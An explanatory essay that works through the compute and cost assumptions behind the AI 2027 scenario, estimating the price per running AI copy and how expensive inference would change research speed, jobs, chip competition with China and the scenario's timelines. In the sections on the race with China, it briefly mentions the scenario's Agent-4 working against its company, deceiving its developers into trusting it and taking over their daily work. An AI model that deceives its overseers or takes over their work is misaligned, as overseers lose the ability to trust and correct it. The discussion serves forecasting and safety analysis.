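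Romeo Dean, a co-author of AI 2027, estimated in *Compute Forecast* (2025) how many copies OpenBrain could run. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow tenfold between March 2025 and the end of 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. The leading company would use 7 million of them in early 2027 and 15 million by the end of the year. Dean then divided the company's computing power among its uses.

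| Use of computing power | 2024 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The share of OpenBrain's compute used to run AI researchers stays at 6% all year, even as they become far more capable. Dean's reason is that OpenBrain already has plenty of research labour by then, and running more copies would take chips away from the experiments the researchers need to run.

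OpenBrain can use its 6% for more copies or for faster ones. Copies on the same chip can share each reading of the model's weights from memory, so adding copies raises the total output. But the chip also reads each copy's own stored text, so each additional copy slows all of them. Dean works out two extremes for a 10-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expects in 2027.

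| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model on each chip, shared by 440 copies | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| One model across ten chips, shared by ten copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The copies in the second arrangement are 30 times as fast, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as much. Dean expects OpenBrain to choose something in between, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, or about 20 times the speed of human thought. By the end of the year it has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, because it has more chips and because better algorithms have shrunk the model to 2 trillion parameters. (The forecast's summary gives a different figure for the end of 2027, about a million copies at 50 times human speed.)

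The scenario's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed do as much thinking as Dean's 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed. Each group is equivalent to 6 million people thinking around the clock.

### What one copy costs

Dean doesn't give a price per copy, but his figures imply one. The estimate here is not his:

*cost per copy per day = 6% of quarterly spending on computing ÷ (copies × 90 days)*

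Dean expects OpenBrain to spend $20 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2027. Six percent of that is $1.2 billion, or about $44 per copy per day. Since each copy thinks about 20 times as fast as a person, a day of thinking at human speed costs about $2.

| Quarter of 2027 | Budget for AI researchers | Copies | Cost per copy per day | Cost per human-speed day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.2 billion | 300,000 | $44 | $2.22 |
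| Second | $1.5 billion | 400,000 | $42 | $1.65 |
| Third | $1.8 billion | 500,000 | $40 | $1.28 |
| Fourth | $2.7 billion | 600,000 | $50 | $1.34 |

A human-speed day here means 24 hours of thought. An eight-hour working day costs a third as much, or 74 cents in the first quarter.

That is the cost of one copy's thinking, but one copy may not do the work of one engineer. In the scenario, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. That is four copies per sped-up coder, though a footnote gives the number as about eight. An eight-hour day of a top coder's work would then cost $3 to $6, less than a hundredth of the engineer's pay of $960.

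The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several. The 6% comes from Dean's division of computing power, which he calls "a best guess not an informed forecast". His quarterly figures for 2027 add up to $120 billion, but another of his tables gives $100 billion for the year, which would lower the cost per copy by a sixth. He prices the specialised chips at $600,000 each. If OpenBrain owned the 4,000 it needs in early 2027 and used them for four years, a copy would cost only about $5.50 a day.

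### Early 2027 with thirteen copies

Now suppose Agent-3 is just as capable and fast, but each copy costs $1 million a day to run. Agent-2 and the earlier models cost the same as before. OpenBrain's budget of $1.2 billion a quarter is about $13.3 million a day, which pays for 13 copies of Agent-3 instead of 300,000.

Each copy still thinks 20 times as fast as a person and never stops, so it does 60 eight-hour days of thinking every day. If its thinking is as productive as an engineer's, each eight-hour day of work costs about $16,700, or 17 times the engineer's pay.

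*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. The best guess of Jurkovic, one of the project's forecasters, was that the first systems with the necessary skill would be "prohibitively expensive", and that their cost would have to fall 10- to 100-fold before they were cheaper than a human engineer. A system that costs 17 times the engineer's pay is near the bottom of that range. Jurkovic also thought it plausible that developers would always keep running costs low, in which case the first such system would already be cheap.

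An expensive Agent-3 wouldn't count as a superhuman coder, because Lifland and Jurkovic's definition includes a cost condition. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The scenario's date of March 2027 is therefore for a cheap system, and an expensive one with the same skill could exist earlier.

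Lifland estimated that reaching this cost and speed would take 6.9 months, starting from a system that matches people on both, and Jurkovic estimated six months. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who also contributed, estimated 13.5 months. All these estimates have wide ranges. In December 2025, Lifland added that his reasoning contained a mistake, and that without it he would have estimated 0.7 years from one set of data and 1.9 years from another.

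At first, OpenBrain's research would slow down surprisingly little. Agent-2 had already tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, and Agent-3's 200,000 copies raise it only to four times the normal pace. With only 13 copies, OpenBrain would continue at about three times the normal pace, plus whatever those copies could add. They would do as much thinking as 780 people working eight hours a day, a large addition to a company of about 3,000. But the same $1.2 billion would pay about 20,000 engineers for the quarter, if OpenBrain could find that many with the right skills.

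OpenBrain would lose more later in the year, when it uses Agent-3 to build training environments and produce examples of successful research for the next models to learn from. In early 2027, it spends 27% of its computing budget, or $5.4 billion a quarter, on generating training data. That would pay for about 2,400 trillion tokens from Agent-3 at $44 per copy per day, but only about 107 billion at $1,000,000, less than a twenty-thousandth as many. Agent-4 might then arrive years late, or OpenBrain might have to train it on data from weaker models.

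An expensive Agent-3 might not be possible on this schedule, because training it requires running it on enormous numbers of practice tasks. A developer that can afford only 13 copies for research would also struggle to pay for those runs.

### From too few experiments to too few researchers

To make progress, an AI company needs people or machines to design and program experiments, and computing power to run them. Suppose each experiment takes 20 days of a skilled person's work to prepare and $100,000 of computing power to run. OpenBrain's budget for experiments in early 2027 is 14% of $20 billion, or $2.8 billion, enough for 28,000 experiments in the quarter.

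| | Cheap copies | Expensive copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 300,000 | 13 |
| Experiments they can prepare in a quarter | 81 million | 3,510 |
| Experiments OpenBrain can afford to run | 28,000 | 28,000 |

If copies are cheap, doubling the experiment budget in this example would double the number of experiments, while doubling the number of copies would add none. If copies are expensive, the reverse is true, and seven eighths of the experiment budget goes unused unless people or cheaper models prepare the remaining experiments.

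The example exaggerates, because extra labour would also produce better-designed experiments. The scenario has the same pattern in a milder form. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each do a year's worth of thinking every week, but algorithmic progress is only about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI, because OpenBrain lacks the computing power for more experiments.

Lifland explained in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety, why extra coders help less and less. In his newer model, even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold, because at that point the company can program any experiment instantly but cannot run more of them or choose better ones. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, has a much higher limit. In the model, someone with five times better taste gets five times as much from the same computing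 power.

Choosing experiments takes much less labour than programming them, so a few expensive copies could still be worth using to choose experiments, while people and cheaper models could do the programming. One copy costs $90 million a quarter, so it pays for itself if it makes OpenBrain's $2.8 billion of experiments 3.2% more valuable. By the end of the year, when OpenBrain spends nearly $16 billion a quarter on experiments, an improvement of 0.6% would be enough.

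The copy would have to choose better than the best human researchers, though, since even a very highly paid scientist costs far less than $90 million a quarter. Agent-3 probably couldn't. It is a superb programmer, but OpenBrain finds research taste hard to train and keeps its human researchers partly for that reason. Agent-4 could, because a single copy is better at AI research than any human. At that price, Agent-3 would be nearly useless to OpenBrain, while 13 copies of Agent-4 might still direct all of the company's research.

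### Customers and jobs

In the scenario, Agent-3-mini causes a surge of new software companies, and employers nearly stop hiring programmers. By October 2027, AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point over the year, partly because AI has also created jobs.

At that point about 18% of OpenBrain's computing power, worth roughly $60 million a day, serves customers. If Agent-3-mini costs a tenth of the third-quarter figure of $40 a day per copy, OpenBrain can run 15 million copies for them. If Agent-3 costs $1,000,000 a day and the mini version $100,000, it can run 600. Each copy does 60 working days of thinking per day, so one working day would cost nearly $1,700, still more than the engineer costs. OpenBrain would sell the system to a few banks, drug companies and governments, and almost nobody would lose a job to it.

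That wouldn't bring back the jobs already lost to weaker models. In the scenario, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil by late 2026, when the best public model is Agent-1. These weaker models remain cheap in the expensive version.

A company might also withhold a system that is cheap to run. Scott Alexander, another co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI companies probably won't release many models in the middle of an intelligence explosion, because they would rather spend their resources on going faster. In the scenario, OpenBrain doesn't release the full Agent-3 in the months before Agent-4, although it could afford to run hundreds of thousands of copies.

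### Weight theft and the race with China

In the scenario, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027. They use an insider's access to copy the model in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, has about half of OpenBrain's computing power. With half the budget, it could run 150,000 copies of a stolen model if each cost $44 a day, but only six if each cost $1,000,000 a day.

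The spies would then have more reason to steal methods for making the model cheaper to run. OpenBrain would find these harder to protect than the model's weights, which fill several terabytes. It can slow the theft of the weights by closing its fastest internet connections, but an employee can explain many of its algorithmic secrets in conversation. In the scenario, one spy keeps passing these secrets to Beijing until August.

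China is short of chips in both versions. With cheap copies, DeepCent falls behind because it can run fewer experiments. With expensive ones, it can also run fewer of the best AI researchers. Export controls on chips would therefore still matter with expensive copies, perhaps more than with cheap ones.

The race would be less frantic with expensive copies. In October 2027, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, which shows signs of working against the company. DeepCent is two months behind. At 50 times the normal pace, a two-month lead amounts to more than eight years of algorithmic progress, so a pause looks like a huge sacrifice, and in the first ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. At three times the normal pace, the same lead amounts to six months of progress. The committee might be much more willing to give that up, and the safety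 team would have more time to collect evidence.

A system that is expensive to run could still be misaligned. Thirteen copies of a system that deceives its developers might still persuade them to trust it, and Kokotajlo's argument about political influence without mass automation applies here. But thirteen copies couldn't take over most of OpenBrain's daily work, as Agent-4 does in the scenario.

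### Objections to the research speed

Critics found errors in the forecast of when coding automation would arrive, and the forecasters have corrected several of them. In the original model, if AI doubled the productivity of research, progress became twice as fast. This left out diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more work. The correction in May 2025 moved the median date in Lifland's two models by 13 months and eight months.

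In December 2025 the forecasters reported another bug, which had overstated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. In their example, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. The bug had shifted the median forecast by about nine months. The same month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old models and put full automation of coding three to five years later than they had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups from early AI.

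These corrections matter even more if the first system is expensive. Suppose better algorithms normally cut running costs threefold a year and better chips cut them 1.3-fold. If AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress, costs fall about 35-fold a year, and the cost of running a copy drops from $1,000,000 a day to $44 a day in under three years. Without the speed-up, the same drop takes more than seven years.

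Nobody has measured the actual speed-up well. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 contained estimates from 30% to 700%, and the project's staff replied that they wished they had better data. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast. A METR study had found a speed-up of 4% to 20%, which METR considered too low, while employees in an Anthropic survey reported a fourfold speed-up. Kokotajlo thinks the speed-up would be about 20-fold by the time AI can replace the programmers entirely.

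The same update makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because the model now includes the time a company needs to retrain its AI before it can benefit from a new algorithm.

One forum reader objected that recent progress had relied on spending more and more per task, so a system able to automate coding might exist in 2031 but be affordable only in 2035. The model's authors replied that they would then date automation to 2035, because their definition includes efficiency. They also doubted that extra inference explained most of the recent gains, and argued that abilities that are very expensive at first reliably become cheap very quickly. Benchmark price data supports the last claim.

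By mid-2026, the forecasters judged that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, AI would be able to replace OpenBrain's programmers in mid-2027 rather than in March. They also listed some clear misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026, but this had not happened. They also thought OpenAI and Anthropic were less secure than was assumed in the scenario.

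### Objections to the spending, and the 2026 figures

Another critic doubted that anyone could pay for so much computing power. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will earn $140 billion in 2027, whereas OpenAI at the time didn't expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. The critic also argued that large businesses often take more than six months to agree to a major software purchase, so a lead of three to nine months would bring in less money than forecast. The authors replied that the revenue forecast depends on the scenario's rapid progress, and that companies would pay a great deal for agents that good.

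The critic is probably right about slow sales, but AI revenue has been growing very fast. The 2026 update notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, although the forecasters expected this growth to slow.

Dean's forecast of total investment looks reasonable so far. He expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026, and the four large technology companies alone plan about $730 billion of capital spending this year. Some of that pays for things other than AI, but many other companies and governments are building data centres too.

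Dean expected the leading company to have an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and to use about 55% of them for generating data, serving customers, running AI researchers or monitoring. That is about 550,000, close to Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had about 480,000 for inference that year.

He expected the company to spend $30 billion on computing in 2026, or $40 billion in another of his tables, and to use 4% of its computing power for AI researchers. That share of the spending comes to $1,100 to $1,500 a day for each of OpenBrain's 3,000 employees in the scenario. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by August 2026. The mean is probably higher, because a few heavy users can raise it a lot, but employees outside research may use much less.

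The price of a copy is harder to reconcile with current figures. At 230 tokens a second, a copy writes about 20 million tokens a day, so $44 a day works out to $2.24 per million. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 writes. At that price, even if reading were free, a copy would cost about $800 a day, and OpenBrain's budget for early 2027 would pay for about 17,000 copies instead of 300,000. Anthropic's price includes its profit, and Dean assumes OpenBrain designs its own specialised chips, so the actual number of copies could be much higher. But even 17,000 copies at 20 times human speed would do as much thinking each day as a million people working eight-hour days.
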